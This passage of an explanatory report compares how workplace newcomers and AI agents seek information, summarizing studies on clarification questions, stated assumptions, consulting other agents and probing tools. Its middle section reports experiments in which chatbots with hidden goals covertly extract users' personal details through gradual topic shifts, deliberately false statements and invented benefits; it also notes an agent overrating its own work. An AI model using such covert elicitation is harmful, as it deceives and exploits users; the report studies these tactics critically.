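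When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly identified ambiguous questions more than half the time, and many did so 60% to 80% of the time. When asked to answer such questions, they almost always answered without asking for clarification. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

The contrast is real, but "knowing" overstates what the models did as judges, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would identify all the ambiguous ones without being able to tell them apart from the clear ones. The researchers had also told the models to answer. A person asked "Who played Annie?" in a quiz would probably name an actress too, even if they knew there were several. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5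 Sonnet, are also old now, and they were answering trivia rather than carrying out tasks with tools.

Su and Cardie then repeated the test and gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages. The models answered more questions correctly but asked for clarification even less often. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a sign that the question is answerable, so the model stops considering other readings.

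This seems to conflict with the HiL-Bench test, in which Claude found far more gaps when it had more material. The kind of material may explain the difference. Seven similar rating columns in a database make it obvious that "overall rating" is unclear, whereas a passage about the 1982 film of *Annie* gives an answer and no reason to look for another. An agent with the $4,200 invoice could find either kind of material in the approval log. If some small invoices have one approval and others have two, it has a reason to ask, but if it finds a single $3,000 invoice that went out on one approval, it may well assume that one is enough and not ask.

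### Questions in everyday use

Data from actual use are more favorable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

The researchers grouped the reasons why Claude Code stopped work of its own accord. The most common were:

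| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The 13% most closely matches the gaps in HiL-Bench, although offering a choice of approaches can also clarify what the user meant. Claude itself did the classifying because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

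An agent can ask often and still miss most of what it should ask about, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the coding tasks in HiL-Bench. It asked an average of 4.7 questions, more than the average number of gaps (3.55) and more than any of the other three models. Yet it found only 35% of the gaps, because most of its questions were about something else.

Interruptions are also a low standard for comparison, because people rarely interrupt. New users did so in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) and experienced users in about 9%. Suppose that 1,000 turns contain 400 gaps, and that Claude Code asks about 120 of them while people interrupt 70 times. Claude Code would be asking about 1.7 times as often as people interrupted, but it would still fail to ask about 70% of the gaps. HiL-Bench can measure that percentage because the researchers planted the gaps. Nobody has that figure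 for ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions and may not stop at the right moments.

The increase in questions on complex tasks is also limited evidence that Claude Code has some sense of when it is uncertain, as Anthropic suggests it does. Complex tasks probably contain more gaps, so an agent that always noticed the same small share of gaps would ask more questions on those tasks too.

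Circumstances explain some of the remaining difference. Su and Cardie's models were instructed to answer a question, while Claude Code works with a user who is there to reply, in a product with features that encourage consultation. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Consistent with this, Claude models also asked the most in Su and Cardie's tests, though at a rate of only 5%.

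### Why agents fail to ask

The overt question has a full counterpart in agents. An agent asks its principal in plain words, as a newcomer asks a supervisor, and both ask because the other party has the answer and can give it quickly.

When newcomers know what they need to ask but keep quiet, the usual reason is embarrassment. Agents often don't ask because they haven't identified a question to ask. The GPT models in HiL-Bench mostly failed to detect that anything was missing. Claude missed most of the gaps when it couldn't explore the database, even though it was as free to ask as before.

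When a model recognizes a problem but says nothing, its behavior looks more like embarrassment. Su and Cardie's instructions to answer may explain some of these cases, as may training that rewards a direct answer or a finished task over a question. None of these studies tested whether an agent asks less when its principal reacts badly to questions, which would suggest something like social cost. But the Qwen3 experiment shows that rewards and penalties can change how a model asks, so developers could unintentionally produce an agent that responds this way.

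Until there is evidence of that, people and agents need different remedies. A supervisor can help a nervous newcomer by saying there are no stupid questions. For an agent that hasn't noticed the gap in the invoice policy, access to the approval log will help more.

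## Indirect questions and disguised conversations

A new employee who doesn't want to ask the supervisor openly about the $4,200 invoice can hint at the question or hide it in ordinary conversation. Agents often do something like hinting, and they can hide a question in conversation when someone tells them to.

### Hints, politeness and disguise

Harrison connects indirect questions with Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1978 account of politeness. In that account, face has two sides, the desire for others' approval and the desire not to be imposed on. A question about approvals can threaten both, because the employee may look ignorant and the supervisor has to stop and answer. Brown and Levinson thought the threat grows with the social distance between the two people, the listener's power over the speaker, and the size of the request. People tend to be less direct when the threat is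 greater.

Brown and Levinson also distinguish softening a request from going "off record". An employee who says, "Sorry to bother you, but does this one need a second approval?" has softened the question but is still asking it. Going off record means saying something with more than one reasonable interpretation, so that nobody can hold the speaker to any one of them. "I suppose the small ones can just go out" could be a request for information or just a remark, so a supervisor who doesn't know the rule can let it pass.

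An indirect question works only if the listener at least partly recognizes that the speaker wants to know something, while a disguised conversation must hide this from the listener to work.

| What the employee says | Tactic | What the employee wants the listener to notice |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry to bother you, but does this one need a second approval?" | Overt question, politely put | That this is a question |
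| "I suppose the small ones can just go out." | Indirect question | That a correction would be welcome |
| "At my last job we needed a signature for everything." | Disguised conversation | Only a complaint about paperwork |

This boundary depends on the speaker's intention, so it is hard for others to see. In an example from Harrison's coding scheme, a contestant says how upsetting the head chef's remarks were and how hard it was to work out what had gone wrong. Harrison classes this as a disguised conversation, but a sympathetic colleague might easily take it as a hint and explain.

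Berger and Kellermann, in *Acquiring Social Information*, point out that people usually pursue several goals at once in a conversation. A parent in a clothes shop who asks a child, "That's a nice one, isn't it?" is mainly trying to influence the child's choice. An employee who complains about paperwork over lunch may want both to learn the approval rule and to have some company. The conversation is disguised to the extent that the employee chose the subject to learn the rule and is hiding that purpose.

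### Stated assumptions and drafts

An agent's closest equivalent to an indirect question is a stated assumption. An agent might write, "I am treating invoices under $5,000 as needing one approval," much as a newcomer might say, "I suppose the small ones can just go out." Both statements contain a guess that the manager can correct without having to answer a question.

Drafts and plans work similarly. An agent can prepare the payment and show it to the manager before releasing it, and a coding agent can write a plan before changing any files. The manager then reacts to a specific proposal, which is often easier than answering a general question about what the agent needs to know.

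But a good stated assumption points out the gap in the speaker's knowledge that a hint would conceal. If the supervisor misses the hint, the invoice is still unpaid and the employee can try something else. An agent that states an assumption, however, usually carries on, so the payment goes out even if the manager never reads the assumption. A draft is safer because nothing happens until the manager approves it, although a busy manager may approve it without looking.

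### Asking compared with offering an answer

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches using ambiguous requests and a simulated user who has one interpretation in mind. For example, "How many goals did Ronaldo score?" could be about the Portuguese player or the Brazilian one. At each turn, the model can ask a question or offer an answer. If the answer rests on the wrong interpretation, the user explains what they meant. The user answers questions about things that matter to them and responds to other questions by telling the model to use its best judgment. The conversation ends when the model's answer fits the user's interpretation, or after ten turns.

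An answer in this experiment therefore works like a draft. With no guidance about ambiguity, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tended to answer immediately and let the user correct it. Dutta and colleagues then told it to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity. They also tried a more selective set of instructions, which they wrote after using an AI tool to look for recurring mistakes in 600 conversations. These are the results on AmbigQA, a set of 1,142 ambiguous factual questions with 3,649 interpretations:

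| | No guidance | Told to ask | Selective instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions per conversation | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions per conversation | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Turns per conversation | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| Accuracy | 63.47% | 59.80% | 64.68% |
| Conversations with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions | 31.84% | 24.61% | 39.49% |

Asking prevented about two thirds of the wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of the conversations, adding about 4.3 turns for each wrong assumption avoided. The model wasted many of those turns on matters the user had already settled. For instance, after a user explained that a "why" question was about capability rather than motivation, the model kept asking about finer distinctions within capability.

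The reason accuracy fell is less clear. The drop of 3.7 percentage points is about four times the standard deviation Dutta and colleagues found when they reran the selective version (0.9 points, averaged over three sets of tasks), although they describe accuracy as largely stable across the approaches. The longer conversations may have confused the model, or some may have reached the ten-turn limit.

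The tradeoff was much better when the task was to draw a chart from a table. Asking then took only about 1.1 extra turns for each wrong assumption avoided, and accuracy rose slightly, from 69.48% to 70.06%. The table limits what a request for a chart can mean, so a question is more likely to be useful. The invoice task is more like the chart task than like trivia, because the only doubt is whether the invoice needs one approval or two. An agent should be able to settle that with one question.

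With the selective instructions, which look like a good compromise, the model still made 84% as many wrong assumptions as it did with no guidance. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong assumption does. In this experiment it does very little, because the simulated user checks every answer and corrects every misunderstanding. A real person who asked about the Brazilian Ronaldo might accept the Portuguese player's total without noticing the mistake. The experiment therefore makes answering first look safer than it would be in an office.

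### When nobody corrects the assumption

In another experiment, nobody corrected the agents. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The researchers removed details from the questions, such as the period or place, the technical terms, or the kind of answer the user wanted. They then graded the agents' reports against the original questions.

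People do leave out such details. Three junior researchers used one of these agents for two weeks and rewrote questions that had produced unsatisfactory answers. Of their 203 final versions, 176 contained information missing from the original.

Wen and colleagues used a language model to sort the agents' responses into three groups: those that asked the user for clarification, those that stated an assumption and continued, and those that showed no sign of noticing a problem. The model's classifications agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 192. These are the results for two of the three sets of questions, with all the removable details taken out:

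| | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResearchQA** | | | |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| **DeepResearch Bench** | | | |
| DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

The agents mostly didn't notice, which fits the earlier finding that agents often fail to ask because they haven't identified a question. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption, although on ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 asked more often than it assumed.

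In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed the ambiguity. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice ambiguity mainly when it is severe, and any guess is then more likely to be wrong. Stating an assumption is also meant to let somebody correct it, and nobody could do so here.

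One question was about how temperature affects the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap its prey. When Wen and colleagues replaced the name with "a fungus", DR Tulu's score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Its output stated that it was interpreting the question in terms of two kinds of fungal structure. A user who read that statement could have supplied the name immediately.

A user who missed the statement might not have spotted the problem from the rest of the report. Removing details did not significantly change how often the cited sources supported the agents' claims, even though the reports answered the original questions much less well. Similarly, an agent could accurately quote the approval policy to support a payment that breaks the department's unwritten rule.

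Real managers will correct some assumptions and miss others, and a missed one can persist after the task ends. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 80 sessions between support agents and users with 24 personal attributes, such as age, occupation and income. Agents with memory often relied on something from an earlier session without stating it outright. For example, an agent might plan around a user's changing shifts without checking that the user still worked them.

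The simulated users left most of these assumptions uncorrected, which was usually harmless because few of them were wrong. But users often let the wrong ones pass too. The agent then saved them in its notes and relied on them again, even though its instructions for the notes were to record only what the user had said. Eight people in a pilot also mostly let the agent's assumptions pass, but the researchers had asked them not to state their attributes, which would have discouraged corrections.

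A guess about invoices could become a rule in the same way. The agent tells the manager it is treating small invoices as needing one approval, gets no reply, and saves "small invoices need one approval" for later sessions. The next agent to read that note has no reason to doubt it. It would be safer to put the assumption at the top of the message, wait for a reply before paying, and mark the note as unconfirmed until somebody confirms it.

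### Chatbots built to draw people out

There is good evidence that language models can get information out of people without their realizing it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 502 participants, who thought they were helping to study how people experience chatbots. The researchers combined three open models with four sets of instructions to make 12 chatbots, and each participant talked to one.

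- The *ordinary* chatbot had no instructions to collect personal information.
- The *direct* chatbot openly asked for personal information at every opportunity.
- The *user-benefit* chatbot first helped with the participant's request and then asked.
- The *reciprocal* chatbot also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, and promised confidentiality.

The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most personal information, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot collected less, but still significantly more than the ordinary one. Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, and none reported feeling uncomfortable with it. One participant who talked to a direct chatbot said, "I felt like I was being interrogated."

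Direct questions also produced more false answers. Zhan and colleagues checked the details given by some of the participants who admitted lying against the recruitment platform's records, and confirmed 40 cases. Of these, 33 involved the direct or user-benefit chatbots, four the reciprocal one and three the ordinary one. A friendlier approach may therefore get fewer but more reliable answers.

Even the reciprocal chatbot asked for personal details in plain questions, so participants knew they were giving information, though the chatbot concealed the questions' purpose. In Miller and Jablin's disguised conversation, the newcomer hides the question as well.

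Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) came closer to that in *Power of Words*. They recruited 84 people, mostly students, to use chatbots for help with study, work and everyday life. Some chatbots had a hidden goal of obtaining a particular kind of information, such as financial or medical details. One tactic was to move gradually from a harmless subject to the target, for instance from weekend plans to work-life balance to the user's occupation, which is almost exactly what the employee does over lunch. The tactic obtained the target information in 49.5% of conversations.

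The most successful chatbot estimated how willing and able the user was to share information, changed tactics accordingly, and succeeded in 73.3% of conversations. Zhang and colleagues give two figures, 20.2% and 32.7%, for the success rate of a chatbot with the same hidden goal but none of the special tactics. Participants tended to see the questions as part of the help. One thought the chatbot wanted more information so that it could solve the problem better.

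Zhang and colleagues conclude that users didn't detect the manipulation, but they infer this mainly from users' ratings and comments. Every chatbot in the study had a hidden goal, so they couldn't compare those ratings with ratings of an honest chatbot. They also didn't check whether the information users gave was true, which matters because many of Zhan's participants made things up.

Another of their tactics was to say something false about the user and wait for a correction. A chatbot recommending restaurants might say, "Since you mentioned a special occasion, I'll focus on fine dining options." The user then explains that the budget is modest, which is the information the chatbot was seeking. This tactic succeeded in 46.2% of conversations. An honest agent might state an assumption in the same words, but it would be offering its best guess and seeking a correction so that it could do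 the task properly.

### Whether an agent has a reason to disguise a question

These experiments show what models can do under instruction, but not that an agent would choose to do it, because the researchers supplied the motive. Zhan's models refused a plain instruction to collect personal information and complied only when given a role such as detective.

Newcomers disguise questions mostly to protect their image. Berger and Kellermann describe a diner who is given a chilled salad fork. A child may ask why the fork is cold, but an adult is more likely to watch the other diners to avoid seeming unsophisticated. An AI agent with no image to protect should be able to ask directly.

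An agent could have other reasons to disguise its questions. The most obvious is that somebody tells it to, perhaps a company that wants to know which employees skip approvals. If developers reward an agent for getting full and truthful answers, and people give worse answers to direct questions, the agent may also learn in training to be less direct. That would be close to the newcomer's reason, because the agent would be avoiding a bad consequence of asking openly. An agent might also imitate the roundabout conversations in the text it learned from. None of these studies tested whether agents disguise questions for any such reason without instructions.

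Agents can also get people to reveal things about themselves without trying to. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, nobody told the agents to collect personal details. Once the agent had responded, users directly revealed or confirmed an attribute in 18.5% of their messages when the agent had memory, compared with 12.1% when it didn't. Users' opening messages showed no such difference. The agent's remarks about what it knew or had guessed prompted users to confirm it and add more. This resembles a disguised conversation, except that the agent wasn't hiding a search for information. When the researchers told agents not to bring up or presuppose personal attributes unless the user did, the amount that could be inferred about users fell to about the level without memory, and the agents were just as helpful.

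An honest agent doesn't have to explain the purpose of every question, but it can't say something it believes is false to provoke a correction, or invent a benefit for answering. One of Zhang's chatbots got a student's phone number by offering study reminders that didn't exist. If the person wants to know why the agent is asking, it should tell them, and it should volunteer the reason if knowing it would probably affect whether they answer. For example, a colleague might happily chat about how approvals work, but be more careful on learning that the agent will report the conversation to the finance manager.

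A useful test of an indirect approach is whether it would still work if the other person knew its purpose. A hint would, because the speaker wants the listener to understand it, but a disguised conversation would not. That includes the employee's chat over lunch, although a colleague who found out would probably just laugh. An agent has less excuse for disguising its questions, since it can ask openly without embarrassment.

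The indirect question has a partial counterpart in agents. An agent that states an assumption or submits a draft is offering a guess and inviting a correction, as a newcomer does with an indirect question. The reasons may also overlap a little, if this spares the principal an interruption. But agents don't seem to state assumptions to save face, and nobody has shown that they state them more often when their principals react badly to questions.

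The disguised conversation has no demonstrated counterpart in ordinary office agents. An agent instructed to draw people out is only a partial counterpart, because it does so for someone else's reasons.

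## Third parties, colleagues' tools and other agents

The employee with the $4,200 invoice could also ask somebody other than the supervisor. The colleague at the next desk may well know the answer, and the supervisor doesn't have to find out that the employee had to ask. Agents can also ask third parties, including other agents.

### Why newcomers ask someone else

Third parties can stand in for an absent or unapproachable supervisor or confirm an answer, and they sometimes know more than the supervisor does. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research on why people go to lower-ranking colleagues to learn a group's norms. Dannals, one of the researchers, explains that senior people can get away with more, so they may pay less attention to the norms. For example, a finance director whose payments always go through on one signature may not know that junior staff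 get theirs sent back.

Newcomers also tend to ask the peers they are closest to, and Rajamäki and Mikkola report that employees value information more when they know the colleague well. Closeness makes asking easier, but a friend is no more likely than anyone else to be right about invoices. Pringle gives the example of asking an office coordinator in another city about paid time off. That coordinator does the same job, and nobody nearby hears the question. This works well for questions about software both offices use, but the other office may have different unwritten rules about approvals.

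The main risk is that a colleague passes on wrong information. The colleague may present a guess as a rule, or leave out a condition, so that "two approvals for that supplier" becomes "two approvals". The supervisor could have corrected the error but doesn't know that anyone asked.

Gossip is a risk when the question is about a person. A newcomer who asks John why Susan was upset gets John's version, and John may tell Susan who asked.

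### Asking a tool and reading a record

It is usually obvious whether a human newcomer is asking a colleague or looking something up, but it can be unclear with an agent, because in both cases the agent sends a request to a tool and gets text back. This report treats the request as a third-party inquiry if a person or system composes an answer to it, and as observation if the agent reads a stored record. One test is whether the text would have been the same if the agent had never asked.

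A chatbot that answers from the company wiki is a third party by this test, even though the wiki is a record. If the policy on the wiki doesn't mention small invoices, the chatbot may still reply, "Invoices under $5,000 need one approval." This reply turns a gap in the policy into a rule, and an agent that relies on it can't see the gap unless it opens the wiki page.

Other cases work out as follows:

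| What the agent does | Tactic |
|---|---|
| Uses a search tool that returns passages from the wiki word for word | Observation |
| Reads an old chat thread in which a colleague answered somebody else | Observation |
| Reads notes that another agent saved last month | Observation |
| Messages a colleague's AI assistant, which writes a reply | Third party |
| Sends a helper agent through the approval log and reads its summary | Third party |

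In the last case, the agent could have read the log itself, but the helper chooses what to include and can therefore introduce the same second-hand errors as a colleague could.

### Simulated coworkers

In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents could get information from coworkers. They built an imaginary software company with its own websites, files and chat system, and gave agents 175 tasks. Language models played the coworkers, each with a name, role and responsibilities. The researchers aimed to make the tasks clear enough that a human worker wouldn't need to ask the person who set them for clarification, but might need to ask colleagues. In one finance task, the agent had to contact the right finance director to settle some ambiguous points.

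In results from September 2025, the best agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and completed 30.3% of the tasks. Most models did poorly on tasks that involved the chat system, and Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that the models lacked communication skills.

In two of the reported failures, an agent didn't reach the right person. In one, an agent asked a coworker called Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi, but the agent treated the task as finished without contacting her. In the other, an agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to ask, so it gave another user that person's name.

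The low scores on chat tasks are weaker evidence than these examples. Any task that required the chat system counted as a chat task, so an agent could converse well and then fail on a spreadsheet. Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, added finance tasks to the same simulated company and found that agents struggled more with finding files and delivering their work correctly than with arithmetic. Xu and colleagues also had no human scores for comparison.

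All these scores are now history, because the models are several generations old. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 rerun, and newer workplace benchmarks measure somewhat different abilities:

- *SlackBench* (2026) has 140 tasks that require agents to find answers in a project's chat messages, documents and code. The best of 33 models and agent setups scored about 80%, and most scored below 66%. This is mainly a test of reading what colleagues have already written.
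- *WorkWorlds* (2026) has agents look for evidence in a simulated company. They met 68.0% of the grading criteria when the company had been built before the tasks, and 76.7% when experts had assembled the materials around each task. Agents may therefore find real companies harder than benchmarks that contain little irrelevant material.
- *AutoBuddy* (2026) simulates an organization in which colleagues send the agent requests. An automatic check makes sure that each request states what the correct result depends on, such as the recipients, which leaves the agent less to ask about.

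Current agents are much better at office work than those of 2025, but it is still unknown how much better they are at deciding which coworker to ask and following up on the answer.

### Following referrals

In the Chen Xinyi case, the agent failed to follow a referral. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent specifically to follow referrals. Tacit knowledge is what people know from experience and haven't written down. The agent's job was to document a company's data table by interviewing employees, who were again played by language models.

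The agent starts with the table's name, its column names and the company's organization chart. It greets an employee near the bottom of the hierarchy and asks a question about the table. After that, it updates its description of the table, scores the new version out of 10, lists what is missing, and decides whether to continue with this person or try another. If an employee mentions a colleague who may know more, the agent moves that colleague to the top of its list.

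Before each run, the researchers spread knowledge through the company the way a disease spreads. One employee, "patient zero", knew everything about the table. Others picked up individual facts through their contacts and became less likely to pass them on over time. The researchers varied the size and shape of the company, how easily facts spread, and the number of columns in the table. They ran each of the 288 combinations three times, for 864 simulations.

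The main result is "full-knowledge recall" in 820 of the 864 runs (94.9%). This is much less impressive than it sounds, because "full-knowledge recall" means only that the final description mentioned every column, and the agent had the column names from the start.

Other measures are more informative about what the agent learned. It gave its own final descriptions an average score of 7.43, but 6.75 when it rescored them alongside the original description. So it somewhat overrated its work when it couldn't see what it had missed. Its instructions reserved a score of 8 for descriptions that included tacit knowledge, such as which columns are useful together, so even by its own scores the average description fell short of what the system was meant to collect.

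The agent often succeeded without reaching patient zero, the expert. It reached patient zero in 48% of runs in companies of 20 people, but in only 14% in companies of 200, after an average of 36 contacts (including repeat visits). Reaching patient zero had almost no correlation with how faithful the descriptions were to the original (−0.06). Zuin and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on finding the one person who knows everything.

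That may be right, but the correlation could hide a benefit. The agent reached patient zero more often in companies where facts had spread poorly, and good descriptions are hardest to write in those companies. If talking to the expert made up for that disadvantage, the correlation would still be close to zero.

The simulation also leaves out much of the risk of asking third parties. Each employee either knows a fact or doesn't, so facts don't become distorted as they spread. In a real office, the fifth person to hear about the approval rule may have it wrong.

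The agent starts with junior employees to avoid burdening their superiors, which resembles a newcomer's concern about social cost. But the researchers gave it that rule, and it didn't learn from experience that senior people dislike being interrupted.

### Agents that consult other agents

Asking around works only if people mention what matters. Newcomers often don't know enough to ask a precise question. If they ask about a supplier, for example, a colleague who knows that the company is in a dispute with it has to think to say so.

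In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with Hidden Profile, a task that Garold Stasser and William Titus devised in 1985 for groups of people. The group has to choose the best of several candidates. The facts everyone has point to the wrong candidate, and the group can identify the right one only by combining the facts that individual members hold. Human groups often fail because they mostly discuss what they all already know.

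In each group, all the agents used the same model. Some groups had ordinary instructions, and others also had advice from theories of collaboration, such as to keep track of what teammates understand. The researchers ran the task with and without limits on messages. These are the percentages of final votes for the right candidate:

| | Ordinary instructions | With advice | Limited messages | Limited messages, with advice |
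|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 66.7 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advice seems to have done more harm than good. The researchers attribute this to agents sometimes taking the advice as a reason to be polite and agreeing early instead of drawing out what the others knew. Every figure is a multiple of one third, which suggests that some rest on as few as three votes. The results show that capable models can fail to pool information, but there are too few results to rank the models or to establish that advice makes them worse.

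In *Hivemind*, Sundaresan (2026) proposes a system in which agents exchange knowledge on their owners' behalf. Suppose Alice is working on a login problem that Bob solved three months ago. Her assistant sends a query to Bob's system, which searches the notes Bob's assistant has saved and returns the relevant reasoning under Bob's name. Alice and Bob must first agree which subjects to share. If Bob's system has nothing useful, it can refer Alice's assistant to someone else's system.

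Much of this is observation by the test above. Alice's assistant sends a numerical representation of her question, and Bob's system uses it to search stored notes. If Bob's assistant wrote a new answer from those notes, that would be a third-party inquiry.

Sundaresan argues that agents avoid the social obstacles to sharing knowledge because they have no ego or status anxiety and aren't reluctant to approach a senior colleague. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The prototype ran on a single machine with invented data for three people, and it passed nine functional checks, including one referral.

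Not interrupting Bob also has a drawback. If Alice had asked him directly, he could have told her that his solution had stopped working last month. Hivemind shows whose notes an answer came from, but not whether those notes are correct or current. It also can't stop a recipient from copying and passing on what it receives, so gossip remains possible.

### When agreement confirms little

An agent could check an answer by asking a second agent, but the check is worth much less if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

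Suppose two advisers each have an 80% chance of being right about whether the invoice needs one approval or two. If their errors are independent, they will agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they will be right 94% of the time. Now suppose that whenever one is wrong, there is a 90% chance that the other is wrong too. They will agree 96% of the time, so the second adviser will nearly always seem to confirm the first. But when they agree, they will be right only 81% of the time, barely more often than one adviser alone.

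Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, random choices would have matched a third of the time, but two closely related models from Meta matched 97% of the time. Models tended to agree more on errors if they came from the same developer, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong, so asking a second leading model may be a weaker check than it seems.

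*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Correlated errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse than the best model, since it weighted all the models equally, including the weaker ones.

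None of these results includes a comparison with people. People may also fall for the same tempting wrong answer, and two colleagues may share an error because the same supervisor trained them. Two copies of one model probably still share more errors than two colleagues do, because the copies learned from exactly the same material while the colleagues have had different careers.

Agreement between advisers is also stronger evidence when they have read different sources. Two copies that read the same policy may both conclude that one approval is enough, but if one of them reads the approval log instead, its agreement rests on separate evidence. Disagreement between copies is useful too, because it suggests that the question is unclear and that the agent should ask its principal. When the answer matters, the agent should check the original record or ask a person who has a different source of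 information.

### How far the tactic carries over

Third-party inquiry for practical reasons has a full counterpart in agents. An agent that doesn't know who has the answer, or can't reach that person, can ask others and follow their referrals, although the clearest example is a system designed to do this. Agents can also consult others to check an answer, but another copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a second colleague.

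Newcomers sometimes go to a third party to avoid an awkward conversation with their supervisor, and this tactic has only a partial counterpart in AI agents. Agents can also take questions to colleagues instead of their principals, but nobody has shown that they do so more often when their principals react badly to being asked.

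## Testing limits and probing systems

The employee with the $4,200 invoice could pay it with one approval and see what happens instead of asking anybody. A supervisor might give the official rule, "always two", even if nobody in the department follows it. People's reactions to a breach show how much they care about a rule, which they may be unable or unwilling to say. Agents also test limits this way, but the response usually comes from software.

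### Breaking a rule to see who minds

Paying the invoice tests limits only if other people have to react and the employee is watching for their reaction. Silence can be a reaction, but only from people who noticed the payment.

The rule-breaking version, "Garfinkeling", takes its name from sociologist Harold Garfinkel's breaching experiments, in which people broke everyday social rules to expose the assumptions behind them. *Studies in the routine grounds of everyday activities* (Garfinkel, 1964) describes one in which students spent between 15 minutes and an hour at home behaving like boarders. They were polite and formal, avoided personal subjects and spoke only when spoken to. Harvey (2012), in the research methods guide *Researching the Real World*, recounts that nine of the 49 students couldn't do it. Some of the other students' families were bewildered, embarrassed or angry, and asked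 whether the student was sick. Most families were not amused to learn that it was an experiment, and one sister objected that they were not rats.

In another experiment, students insisted that a friend clarify perfectly ordinary remarks. (An agent that asks its user to define every common word is running much the same experiment by accident.)

A newcomer who tries Garfinkeling breaks a rule to find out how much it matters, whereas Garfinkel's students already knew the rules of their own homes. New people make mistakes, so the newcomer, unlike the students, can pass off a deliberate breach as an accident. This limits the social damage, at least for the first few weeks.

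Miller and Jablin's other version, which they call testing, is about relationships. For example, an employee who has been showing the supervisor every payment might stop showing the small ones. If the supervisor doesn't mind, the employee has learned something about how far the supervisor trusts them.

Testing limits may harm someone other than the newcomer. Pringle gives the example of a newcomer who deliberately fails to log an employee's request for time off to find out whether anybody checks. The employee may lose a holiday as a result.

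### Trying a call and reading the error

Agents often learn how a tool works by using it. *Toolcompass* (2026) uses the term "tool trialing" for trying a plausible call, seeing an error and revising the call. An agent might enter the invoice date in the wrong format, get an error from the accounting system, and correct the format.

Probing can be worth encouraging. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) describes ToolMaster, a system that trains models to experiment with tools before using them for the task. The models made more calls, but fewer of their attempts failed and their answers were more accurate. *Toolcompass* reports a training method that greatly reduced tool calls, but models trained with it solved fewer tasks than those trained with a standard method when the apps were unfamiliar. An agent that learns to avoid failed calls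 may also learn to avoid seeking information.

Errors can also reveal rules. If the accounting system refuses the payment because it lacks a second approval, the agent has learned something about approvals as well as about the software. But ways of trying the payment differ a lot in what they risk:

| What the agent does | What responds | What it can learn | What happens if the payment was wrong |
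|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the invoice in a test copy of the system | Software | How payments work | Nothing |
| Asks the real system to check the payment without releasing it | Software | Whether the system would accept it | Nothing |
| Tries to release the payment, expecting a possible refusal | Software | Whether the system accepts it | The money may go out |
| Releases the payment and watches for complaints | People | Whether anybody objects | The money has gone out |

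The third row is the easiest to misjudge. The call is harmless only if the system refuses it, but an agent may think of it as a harmless way to check its permissions. An agent should try such a call only if it would be acceptable for the call to succeed.

A trial is also useless if the agent ignores the response. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed task solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solutions in about 80% of runs but used them in 37–50% of cases. In AppWorld, agents found documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in more than 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. The researchers conclude that agents fetch the information they expect and seldom change their plans when they find something unexpected.

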